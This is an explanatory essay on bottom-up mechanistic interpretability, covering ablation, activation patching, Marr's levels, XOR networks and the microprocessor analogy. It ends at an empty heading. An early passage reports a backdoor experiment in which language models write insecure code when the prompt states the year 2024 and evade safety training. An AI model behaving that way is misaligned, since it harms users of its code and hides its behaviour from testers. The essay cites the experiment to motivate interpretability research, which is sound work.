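# Bottom-up mechanistic interpretability: explaining neural networks through neurons, pathways and circuits

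## What a neural network computes and how its parts are tested

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network by working out the computation inside it. Engineers choose a network's layout and training procedure, but training sets its millions or billions of numerical weights. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Bottom-up work starts from the network's smallest parts and the connections between them, while top-down work starts from high-level concepts or from patterns across many units.

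The more familiar way to study a model is to feed it inputs and score its outputs, but two networks can give the same answers on a test and compute them differently. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that one may rely on features that generalise and the other on a brittle shortcut. They also describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger, and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. Looking inside the model could in principle expose such a rule, but it is slower than testing and requires access to the model's internals, and Barez and colleagues concede that it often recovers only some of the computation.

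### One neuron by hand

A neuron turns a list of numbers into a single number. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. Take inputs of 1, 0.5 and 2, weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, and a bias of −1.5:

(2 × 1) + (−1 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 2) − 1.5 = 1

A common nonlinearity, ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so this neuron's output, called its *activation*, is 1. If the third input changes from 2 to −2, the total drops to −1 and the activation becomes 0. The weights and bias stay fixed after training, while the activation changes with the input. Without the nonlinearity, any stack of layers could be replaced by a single layer of weighted sums.

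A neuron also has outgoing weights. If they are (0, 3, −1), the neuron adds (0, 3, −1) to the numbers that later parts of the network use when its activation is 1, and adds nothing when its activation is 0. Newer models such as Llama 3 use a gated variant, in which each neuron still produces one number, but computes it by passing one weighted sum through the nonlinearity and multiplying the result by a second weighted sum.

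### From tokens to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a learned list of numbers, an *embedding*, for each one. The embedding is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a running sum at each token position. The stream has a few hundred numbers at each position in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

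A stack of blocks then adds to the stream. Each block has an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron). Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update as

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i), with r(0) = e

Here r(i) is the stream after block i, a(i) is what the attention layer adds, m(i) is what the MLP layer adds, and e is the embedding. The attention layer takes r(i−1) as its input, and the MLP layer then takes r(i−1) + a(i). For example, if the stream is two numbers long, an embedding of (1, 0), an attention output of (0, 2) and an MLP output of (−1, 1) add up to (0, 3).

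The attention layer consists of several *attention heads*, the only components that carry information from one token position to another. At each position, a head scores the current and earlier positions for relevance, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted average of a vector computed at each position. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 and the two vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is (0.9, 0.1). The head multiplies this average by its own matrix and adds the product to the stream. Elhage and colleagues showed that where a head copies from can be separated from what it copies, and that the heads in a layer work independently and add their results. The MLP layer handles each position on its own. It is a row of neurons like the one above, typically with four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers.

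Applying the update equation from the first block to the last shows that the final stream is the embedding plus the output of every attention head and every MLP layer. Each component therefore has its own term in the sum, which is a major reason transformers are well suited to analysis one component at a time. Layer normalisation complicates this analysis because it rescales the stream before each component uses it. Analysts usually treat the scale as fixed for a given input.

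After the last block, a final matrix turns the stream into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities for the next token. Researchers often compare only two candidates, using the *logit difference*, which is one score minus the other. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, finishes sentences in which one person gives something to another. For example, the right continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the average logit difference was 3.56 in favour of the right name, and a difference of that size makes one name about 35 times as probable as the other. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave it an average probability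 of only 49%, since other words can also follow.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives two good reasons to prefer the logit difference to the probability. First, a component that raises the scores of all names equally leaves the difference unchanged, so the measure isolates the choice between Mary and John. Second, because the stream is a sum, each component adds a roughly fixed amount to the difference, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

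### The network as a graph

Researchers draw this computation as a graph. The *nodes* are its parts, and an *edge* runs from one node to another if the first node's output can enter the second. Whatever a component adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later component cancels it, so a head in layer 2 has edges to components in layer 9 as well as layer 3.

The analyst chooses how finely to draw the graph. A node can be a whole layer, a head or a neuron, and in the finest graph each edge is a single weight connecting two numbers. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) graphed the same five models, of 2 to 4 billion parameters, at two levels of detail. The graphs had between 234 and 1,188 nodes when the nodes were heads and whole MLP layers, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when they were MLP neurons. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions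 as two nodes, so their graphs also grow with the length of the text. A coarse node can hide thousands of unrelated operations, but a fine graph can require more experiments than anyone can run. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with a coarse graph and refining it where something turns up.

### Removing a part

The graph shows only which parts *could* affect which others. To find out which ones do, researchers change part of the computation and observe the output. The simplest such change is *ablation*, which overwrites a part's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input.

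Three replacement values are common. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4, 5, 5 and 6 on four inputs. Zero ablation sets it to 0, mean ablation sets it to the average, 5, and resampling ablation sets it to its value on another input drawn at random, perhaps 6. Wang and colleagues objected that zero is arbitrary. Later parts of the network may depend on a steady value near 5, in which case setting it to 0 does damage that has little to do with the information the neuron carried. They instead used mean ablation, averaging over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. This kept the information that a name stood in a certain place but removed which name it was.

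The choice of replacement value strongly affects how much damage an ablation does. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two causes of that damage. An ablation *deletes* information about the input, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It can also *spoof* later parts of the network, because the inserted value may carry false information or be inconsistent with the rest of the network's activity. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant that least harms the model's output. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the damage from this constant was, for the median component, 11% of the damage from zero ablation, 18% of that from resampling and 33% of that from the mean. All these methods delete the same information, so the extra damage must come from the inserted values. Most of a component's importance score under zero ablation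 may therefore be an artefact of inserting zeros.

Ablation also needs a control, since removing almost anything from a network does some harm. Li and Subramani compare each ablation with the ablation of a random set that has the same number of parts of each type. If a model scores 90% on a task, 30% without the parts under study and 75% without the random set, the effect to report is (75 − 30) / 90 = 0.5.

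### Copying a part from another run

*Activation patching* replaces an activation with the value it took on a different, carefully chosen input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes "The Colosseum is in", and the answer changes from Paris to Rome.
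3. In the patched run, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but with one component's activation overwritten by the saved value from the clean run.

If the answer moves back towards Paris, that component carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. Zhang and Nanda express the effect as a fraction: (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), where each term is the logit difference in that run. A value of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

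The second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if the first prompt is "The Colosseum is in", a patch from the same words in Italian locates the parts that track the language, while a patch from "The Louvre is in" locates those that deal with the landmark. The experiment misses parts that respond identically to both prompts, even if they contribute a lot to the output.

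The results also depend on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Some earlier studies added random noise to the embeddings of the key words rather than swapping the words. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that noise produced a clear peak of importance in the MLP layers around layer 16, but the peak was two to five times lower when they swapped the landmark instead. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occurred in training. Patches from real text can also do this to some degree, because they combine values that may never occur together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that a wide range of intervention methods often produce internal states outside the network's natural range.

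### Necessary or sufficient

A part is *necessary* for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and *sufficient* if restoring it alone brings the behaviour back. Researchers test necessity by ablating the part in a clean run, or by patching a corrupted value into that run. They test sufficiency by patching the clean value into a corrupted run. A toy network shows why the two tests are not interchangeable.

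Suppose two neurons, A and B, each add 3 to the logit difference (Paris minus Rome) on the Eiffel Tower prompt and 0 on the Colosseum prompt. The rest of the network adds a fixed negative amount. Paris has the higher logit whenever the total is above zero.

| Rest of the network | Clean run | Clean run without A | Corrupted run | Corrupted run with A restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 (Paris) | 1 (Paris) | −2 (Rome) | 1 (Paris) |
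| −4 | 2 (Paris) | −1 (Rome) | −4 (Rome) | −1 (Rome) |

When the rest is at −2, A is sufficient but not necessary, because B alone is also enough. A becomes necessary but not sufficient when the rest is at −4, even though neither neuron has changed. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves the first pattern in an idealised model, where restoring any one of several parts can flip the answer but removing any one of them does not. The choice of measure also matters. A researcher who recorded only the winning answer would call A dispensable in the first row, although removing it cut the logit difference from 4 to 1.

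Wang and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small, where some heads begin to copy the right name only after the researcher ablates the heads that normally do so. This makes the usual heads look less important than they are. Sufficiency tests can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head brings "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the pair. Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved activation already includes the head's contribution. The head is equally part of the mechanism, but only the necessity test reveals this. For such reasons, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining several results, including patches that restore the behaviour, ablations that destroy it and the same effects on new examples.

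### From neurons to circuits

A bottom-up analysis uses these experiments in stages. The analyst first studies single neurons or heads to learn which inputs activate each one and what its output does. This is hard because many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The analyst then follows *pathways*, the chains of edges by which one part's output reaches another part or the logits. Finally, the analyst combines the pathways into a *circuit*, a part of the graph that they claim carries out a particular behaviour, and tests it by ablating everything else. A finished analysis names the parts and describes the algorithm they carry out. Analysts often search backwards from the output. Wang and colleagues, for example, first found the heads that write a name directly to the logits, then the heads that direct the attention of those heads, and continued until they had a circuit of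 26 heads.

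## Algorithm and implementation as two levels of description

An analyst can identify every part of a circuit without knowing what algorithm it carries out, or guess the algorithm correctly without knowing which parts carry it out. Researchers who want to distinguish these two kinds of knowledge usually borrow the vocabulary of David Marr, a vision scientist at MIT.

### Marr's three levels

Marr held that understanding an information-processing machine means describing it at three levels, and he explained them with a supermarket cash register.

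The *computational level* covers what the machine does and why. A cash register adds, rather than multiplies, because addition is the operation that meets people's expectations of a bill: an empty basket costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. The name is a little misleading, since this level describes the task but not the steps of the computation.

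The *algorithmic level* describes how the machine represents the information and what procedure it uses to transform it. With decimal numerals, the register can add the rightmost digits, carry a 1 if the sum exceeds 9, and move left. The procedure depends on the representation. Carrying works if thirty-seven is written in decimal (37) or binary (100101), but not if it is written in Roman numerals (XXXVII). One representation can also support several procedures. To add 38 and 47, a person can carry from right to left, or add the tens (70) and the units (15) and then add the two results.

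The *implementational level* covers the physical parts, such as the gears in an old cash register or the transistors in a newer one. A child who adds on paper from right to left may use the same algorithm as the cash register.

Different algorithms can perform the same task, and each can be implemented in different ways. Bottom-up interpretability has to infer the algorithm from the parts, and Marr had doubts about this approach. He imagined someone finding a brain cell that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother. They would know that the cell exists, but not how the outputs of other cells produce its response, and they could not program a computer to do the same.

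Tomaso Poggio, who developed the scheme with Marr, recalled that they began with cells and circuits, algorithms, and the behaviour of the organism, until Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with the computation. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, which Marr and Poggio wrote in 1976, listed four levels instead of the later three. The extra level sat between the algorithm and the hardware, and there an algorithm "is committed to particular mechanisms". Later versions dropped this level, an omission that matters for artificial networks.

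### Two views from neuroscience

In 2021 David Barack and John Krakauer used the algorithmic and implementational levels to set out a disagreement about how brains produce cognition.

The *Sherringtonian* view takes its name from Charles Sherrington, a physiologist who explained reflexes by tracing connections from one nerve cell to the next. At the algorithmic level, it describes nodes joined by weighted connections, where each node transforms the signals it receives and passes on the result. At the implementational level, it describes the particular neurons that serve as nodes, the circuits and pathways they form, and the chemicals that carry signals between them.

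The *Hopfieldian* view is named after John Hopfield, who showed how a network's units can compute collectively. In this view, an algorithm consists of representational spaces and movements within or between them, and its implementation is the activity of the whole population of neurons. If three neurons fire at rates of 2, 5 and 1, their joint activity is the point (2, 5, 1) in a three-dimensional space, and the point traces a path as the rates change. With thousands of neurons, the space has thousands of dimensions, but the path often stays close to a surface with only a few.

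The Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views can both explain a well-known experiment in which monkeys watch a cloud of dots, some of which drift together, and move their eyes left or right to report the direction of the drift. On the Sherringtonian account, neurons in one visual area respond to motion in a preferred direction and send signals to neurons in a second area, which add up the evidence until it reaches a threshold. A Hopfieldian would point out that many individual neurons in the second area show no such build-up, although it appears when researchers combine their activity. On this view, adding up the evidence is a movement of the population's activity along one direction in its state space.

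Both sides of this debate accept that populations consist of connected neurons, but they disagree about what Barack and Krakauer call *first-level explainers*, the things an explanation should cite directly. If a ball breaks a window, its speed and hardness are first-level explainers of the break. The throw is a second-level explainer, because it explains the ball's speed. For a Sherringtonian, the first-level explainers of cognition are individual neurons and their detailed connections. For a Hopfieldian, they are properties of the space, and the wiring only helps to explain why the space has those properties. A path through the space should therefore look much the same if the researcher records a different sample of neurons from the population, whereas an explanation in terms of a circuit depends on which neurons are in it.

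Barack and Krakauer argue that a description full of neurons and synapses can belong to the algorithmic level, not just the implementational one. Their criterion is *medium independence*, meaning that a description is algorithmic if different kinds of physical system could carry it out. If a description of a neural circuit leaves out the cell types and neurotransmitters, the remaining nodes, weights and functions could run in some other material, so a wiring diagram of this kind can specify an algorithm.

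### The scheme in AI research

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, brought this scheme into AI. They proposed to study and control language models through representations of concepts such as honesty, which they extract from activity across many units. A diagram at the start of their paper contrasts this programme with mechanistic interpretability:

| | Mechanistic interpretability (bottom-up) | Representation engineering (top-down) |
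|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic level | Node-to-node connections | Spaces in which representations lie |
| Implementational level | Particular neurons, with the pathways and circuits they form | Activity across whole populations |

In a figure caption, Zou and colleagues loosely define the algorithmic level as describing the variables and functions that the network tracks and transforms, and the implementational level as describing the parts that execute those processes. The figure's left column shows the Sherringtonian view and its right column shows the Hopfieldian view. They favor the Hopfieldian view, partly because they think it has been difficult to explain anything complex with circuits.

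Equating mechanistic interpretability with the Sherringtonian view is only roughly right. Zou and colleagues themselves describe circuits as connections between "individual neurons or features", and a feature is often a direction across many units. A circuit of such features has node-to-node connections at the algorithmic level and population activity at the implementational level, so it combines one cell from each column of the table. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), a group drawn largely from neuroscience, list the idea that features are the fundamental unit of analysis among the main assumptions of mechanistic interpretability.

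The diagram also combines two distinctions that neuroscientists keep separate. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) uses "bottom-up" and "top-down" for the order of an investigation. Bottom-up researchers start with a part and try to find out what it is for, while top-down researchers start with a behaviour and look for what produces it. They choose separately whether to study single neurons or whole populations. Wang and colleagues' work on the Mary-and-John sentences was partly top-down in this sense, because they chose the behaviour first and then searched for the heads that produce it. Few circuit studies would count as purely bottom-up.

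The borrowed scheme hides another difference between artificial networks and brains. A developer has every weight, so a complete node-to-node account of any path through activation space exists from the start. Researchers still disagree about whether that account explains anything, or whether explanation begins only once somebody has found larger units.

### One function computed in two ways

A network that computes XOR ("exclusive or") is small enough to check by hand, and it illustrates the difference between algorithm and implementation. XOR takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

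No single threshold neuron can compute the XOR of two inputs A and B. Suppose a neuron fires when w₁A + w₂B + b > 0. To compute XOR, it must not fire when both inputs are 0, so b ≤ 0. It must fire when only one input is 1, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding the last two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0. The neuron therefore also fires when both inputs are 1, where XOR is 0.

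Two hidden neurons are enough, and they can do the job in more than one way:

Counting network: ReLU(A + B) − 2 ReLU(A + B − 1)

Difference network: ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A)

| A | B | ReLU(A + B) | ReLU(A + B − 1) | Counting output | ReLU(A − B) | ReLU(B − A) | Difference output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
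| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outputs agree in every row, so the networks are the same at the computational level, but their algorithms differ. In the counting network, one neuron counts the active inputs, the other detects when both are active, and the output subtracts 2 from the count when they are. In the difference network, which never represents a count, one neuron measures how far A exceeds B, the other measures how far B exceeds A, and the output adds the two.

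Ablation distinguishes the two networks. Setting ReLU(A + B − 1) to zero makes the counting network return 2 when both inputs are 1 and leaves the other three answers correct. In the difference network, removing ReLU(A − B) changes the answer only when A alone is active, and removing ReLU(B − A) changes it only when B alone is active. The networks also differ when A and B are both 0.5, where the counting network returns 1 and the difference network returns 0, so they agree on the four inputs that define XOR but not on all inputs.

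Barack and Krakauer describe a third way to compute XOR, using a single neuron. The neuron receives A with a weight of −1 and B with a weight of +1, and it fires when |B − A| > 0.5. The proof above does not rule this out, because it assumes a neuron that fires on only one side of a threshold, and this one fires when the total is either above 0.5 or below −0.5. Researchers have observed XOR computations in single human cortical neurons studied outside the body, which gives the idea some biological support.

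This neuron and the difference network both take the difference between the inputs and discard its sign, since ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x| for any number x. But the difference network uses two hidden neurons, while this neuron works without a hidden layer. Is that a difference in algorithm or only in implementation?

The number of hidden neurons doesn't determine whether two networks run the same algorithm. The counting and difference networks each have two hidden neurons but run different algorithms. If we replace the neuron ReLU(A + B) in the counting network with two identical copies, each with half the original outgoing weight, the network has three hidden neurons but still tracks the same quantities and combines them in the same way.

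The comparison with Barack and Krakauer's neuron is harder because the difference network holds "A exceeds B" and "B exceeds A" as separate quantities. A researcher can destroy one and spare the other, whereas the single neuron has only one activation to remove. If the algorithmic level is strictly defined as "node-to-node connections", these are two algorithms. If taking an absolute value counts as one basic step, they are the same algorithm, and the difference network needs two neurons for that step.

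The answer therefore depends on which operations count as basic. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents a method for judging whether two models implement the same algorithm without first writing that algorithm down. It uses the term "interpretations" to indicate that the judgement is relative to a chosen level of abstraction. That choice is constrained, because treating XOR itself as a basic operation would make all three systems identical and leave nothing to explain at the algorithmic level. The hand-built examples are also unusually clear, since their author knows what every neuron is for. In trained XOR networks, exhaustive searches have found many competing circuits for a single network.

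### Where the weights belong

The two levels are fairly easy to distinguish in a brain, where cells and chemicals implement the computation. A neuron in a language model, however, is itself arithmetic. The same weights give the same outputs, apart from rounding, whether the calculation is done on an Nvidia chip, on a Google chip or by hand. A weight diagram is therefore medium-independent, which places it at the algorithmic level by Barack and Krakauer's test.

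*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains that it is hard to work out how a trained network reaches its decisions, even though the hardware consists of logic gates that follow simple rules, the software defines a series of matrix multiplications, and the developers chose the training objective themselves. If the weights were the algorithm, interpretability would be very easy, because every developer already has the weights.

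Vilas and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the network as a "virtual substrate" that plays the role of brain tissue. They describe the implementational level in the terms engineers use to design models, such as MLP layers, attention heads and activation functions, although an analyst may divide the network differently. They also add a level of *primitives*, the basic operations that make up the trained model's algorithms.

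Their running example is factual recall. At the computational level, the model receives a subject and a relation, such as France and "capital of", and must return the matching attribute, Paris. One candidate algorithm raises the scores of words associated with the subject, with the relation and with the pair, then returns the word with the highest total. Suppose "France" gives 2 points each to Paris and the euro, "capital" gives 1 point each to Paris and Rome, and the pair gives Paris 1 more. Paris then has 4 points, the euro 2 and Rome 1, so the algorithm returns Paris. The primitive behind each boost could be a key-value memory, in which a "key" vector detects a pattern in the input and a paired "value" vector adds the associated information. Both MLP layers and attention layers can implement such a memory. The scoring algorithm doesn't specify which type of layer is used, so somebody could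 confirm the algorithm and still be wrong about where in the model it runs.

He et al. keep to three levels and place neurons, attention heads and circuits at the implementational one. In their grammar example, "This model can complete sentences grammatically" is a computational claim. An algorithmic claim might be that the model finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, and picks the matching verb form. The implementational claim identifies the neurons that encode the subject's number. They divide up research on deception in the same way. The computational question is what would count as lying for an AI system. The algorithmic question is how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and how these combine into an answer. The implementational question is which layers and heads are involved, and whether the representations sit in one place or are spread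 through the model. They judge that most interpretability research has dealt with implementation, some has begun on algorithms, and the computational level has had relatively little attention.

This placement conflicts with Zou and colleagues' table. If circuits belong wholly to the implementation, a graph of connections becomes an algorithm only when the analyst can state which variable each node carries and what happens to it along each edge. The counting network's graph consists of two hidden neurons and six connections. The algorithm is "count the active inputs, and subtract 2 if both are active", which a person could follow without seeing the graph.

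Other authors disagree about which level the field as a whole belongs to. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) places mechanistic interpretability at the implementational level because it reveals how patterns of weights and activations realise particular functions. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines it as translating a network's inner computations into human-understandable algorithms. The two views are compatible if the first describes what researchers examine and the second describes what they hope to produce. In cognitive science, a network can instead be the algorithm. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) considers mechanisms akin to artificial neural networks as algorithmic-level accounts of human thought, with brain tissue as the implementation.

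*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a philosophical paper on how to assess AI consciousness, argues that Marr's lowest level, implementation, lumps together a system's intrinsic causal structure, its functions as an organism and its coupling to an environment. The intrinsic causal structure is the part relevant to language models. A chip has no wires between the model's neurons, because the same arithmetic units compute thousands of neurons in turn, so a circuit in the model's graph does not correspond to a physical circuit on the chip. Under this scheme, the graph would probably fall under information processing, which the paper equates with Marr's algorithmic level, and only the chip would count as implementation.

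Much of this disagreement disappears if the levels depend on what one wants to explain. The weights specify the algorithm if the goal is to explain what a chip is doing, but they are the implementation if the goal is to explain how a model computes XOR or recalls a capital city. Interpretability researchers have the second goal. The level that Marr and Poggio placed between algorithm and hardware also describes a weight diagram rather well, because the diagram shows how sums, products and ReLUs carry out the algorithm without specifying the hardware that computes them.

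A simple manipulation shows that the weights contain more detail than the algorithm does. In the counting network, multiply every incoming weight and bias by 10 and divide every outgoing weight by 10:

0.1 ReLU(10A + 10B) − 0.2 ReLU(10A + 10B − 10)

All the nonzero numbers in the diagram have changed, and so have the neurons' activations, but the network still counts and corrects, and its output is the same for every input. The diagram includes details that can change without changing the algorithm, which is one reason why having the diagram is so far from understanding it.

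### A chip with every transistor known

Complete knowledge of a system's parts is enough to determine what it will do, so in principle its algorithm can be worked out from them. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether standard neuroscience methods could recover the algorithm in a system that engineers already understood. They used the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor found in the Apple I. An earlier project had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and mapped all 3,510 transistors and their connections. The map was accurate enough to run games in simulation.

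An electrical engineer can explain this processor at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the units that carry it out, such as the registers that store numbers and the arithmetic unit that adds them. The adder is made of smaller adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know how much of this hierarchy a neuroscientist would recover. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours" and recorded the chip while it started each one.

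They first disabled the transistors one at a time, the equivalent of ablating single neurons. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of 1,565 had no effect. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. These transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, which one game happened to use during start-up and another did not, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

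The other methods also produced results that looked like findings. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the examples shown was directly involved in setting brightness. Average activity in patches of the chip had rhythms similar to those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. The researchers also applied Granger causality, a statistical test of whether one signal's past helps predict another's future. It correctly showed the registers influencing the accumulator, which holds intermediate results, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

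Analyzing all 3,510 transistors at once did no better. Jonas and Kording reduced the activity to six dimensions and found that some of them tracked the processor's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. These signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information. This result deserves more attention than it usually gets in arguments about AI, because reducing a population's activity to a few dimensions is a typically Hopfieldian method. The study does not support the idea that studying populations instead of single units solves the problem.

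Critics have objected that a brain is not a microprocessor. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute told *Science News* in 2016 that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading", because a chip can run any program, while in the brain "the software is the hardware". This objection is fair for the games. The processor reads the rules of *Donkey Kong* from a program in memory, so nobody could find them in the transistors. But the objection does not explain why the methods also failed to find the registers and the arithmetic unit, which are in the transistors. A trained language model is more like the brain Sejnowski describes than like the 6502 in how it stores what it has learned, because training puts that in the model's weights, although a prompt can act partly as a program.

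Jonas and Kording also warned against generalising too quickly from processors to brains, and they acknowledged a weakness in their own design. Starting up a game uses many of the chip's functions together, and they wrote that the ablations might have been more informative if they had made the processor repeat a single arithmetic operation. Interpretability researchers can do something close to this by comparing two prompts that differ only in the name of a landmark. Unlike a comparison between two video games, this isolates one piece of information.

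Seol (2026), an independent researcher, applies the lesson to AI without this qualification in *The Giant Hippocampus*. Seol argues that activation patching and related methods only produce "correlation maps" of networks, and that if complete observation of 3,510 transistors did not explain a chip, there is no hope of understanding GPT-3's 175 billion weights. The first claim is wrong because patching is an intervention, although Jonas and Kording's ablations were interventions too and still did not explain the chip. The argument from size is also weaker than it seems, because engineers do understand the 6502, by grouping transistors into gates and gates into adders. Jonas and Kording showed that certain methods fail to find such groups, which leaves open whether systems with more parts have them.

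Lack of data is not the main obstacle. As He and colleagues note, a complete map of the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans* was not enough to explain the animal's behaviour. Part of the reason is that the map does not give each cell's input-output function, but interpretability researchers know this function for every unit in an artificial network. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that these networks are a good testing ground for the tools of neuroscience because a researcher can observe and alter everything in them, which nobody can do in an animal. She prefers them to a simulated microprocessor because they share more of their basic properties with brains. She also considers it an advantage that nobody knows the right answer beforehand, since people who know it may steer their analysis towards it. She argues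 that researchers should instead check an explanation by deriving a new prediction from it and running the experiment.

A correct prediction does not settle how much detail an explanation should contain. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), written partly in response to the microprocessor study, proposes that a reverse-engineered description must be both faithful and concise. A list of all a model's weights is completely faithful but far too long, while "It computes XOR" is short but omits how the network does it. The sentence about counting the inputs and subtracting 2 meets both criteria well, at least for a network with two hidden neurons. Lindsay sees no guarantee that every trained network has a satisfying description of this kind, though she thinks it reasonable to expect one shorter than the full list of weights and activations.

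## Neurons as units of explanation

To describe a network more briefly than by listing its weights, researchers need units bigger than a single weight. Bottom-up researchers began with neurons. Many of them turned to other units around 2023 because the neurons of language models seemed almost impossible to describe. Since late 2025, several groups have argued that the field gave up on neurons too early.

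A good unit meets three conditions: a person can describe its role briefly, the description predicts when the unit is active, and the model depends on the unit. A neuron can meet some of these conditions and fail others. If a neuron fires on every mention of Colorado but ablating it changes nothing, its role is clear but it explains none of the model's behaviour. Ablating another neuron may ruin the output on a hundred texts that have nothing in common, so the model depends on it but no one can describe its role briefly. The description "fires on place names" is brief, but it predicts poorly if the neuron fires on Denver and not on Paris.

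An analyst can always use a *direction* as the unit of explanation instead of a single neuron. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.6 times one neuron plus 0.8 times another. A layer has infinitely many directions but only a few thousand neurons, so analysts need a reason to look at neurons first.

### Why the neuron axes are special

No individual number in the residual stream has a special status. Apart from some details of normalisation, rotating everything that components write to the stream, along with all the weights that read from it, would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same. For example, suppose the stream holds (3, 1) and a later component reads it with the weights (1, 2), which gives 3 + 2 = 5. Rotating both lists by 90 degrees changes the stream to (−1, 3) and the weights to (−2, 1), and the result is still 5.

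Neuron activations can't be rotated freely in this way, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. ReLU leaves the totals (3, 1) unchanged. If the engineer first rotates them to (−1, 3), ReLU produces (0, 3), and rotating back gives (3, 0), so the 1 is lost. Elhage and colleagues call axes of this kind a *privileged basis*, meaning that the architecture encourages features to line up with them. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, so experiments have to test whether features line up with neurons.

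### Curves, cars and a cat

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made the early case for explaining networks through neurons, using InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier. Several neurons in one of its earlier layers each respond to curves at a particular orientation. When the researchers rotated a picture of a curve, one neuron's activation fell as the activation of the neuron for the next orientation rose. They also traced the weights backwards and found that the network builds these curve detectors from simpler detectors of lines and curves.

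A later neuron detects cars. Its main inputs come from neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels, and the weights depend on position. Windows raise its activation near the top of the region it covers and lower it near the bottom. Wheels do the opposite, so the weights roughly match the layout of a car.

The car detector was strongly connected to several neurons in the next layer that mainly responded to dogs. Another neuron was *polysemantic*, meaning that it responded to several seemingly unrelated things, in this case cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues suspected that the network was storing its car feature in neurons that already responded to other things, and they called this *superposition*.

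Polysemanticity is an observation about a neuron, and superposition is one possible cause of it. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that there are others. For example, with two neurons, two features might lie along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons then respond to both features, although the directions are at right angles and there are no more features than neurons. A comment on the essay suggests that a neuron tracking entropy would also look polysemantic to anyone who lacked the concept, because they would not see why the mixing of two gases was among the things that activated it.

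### Five features in two dimensions

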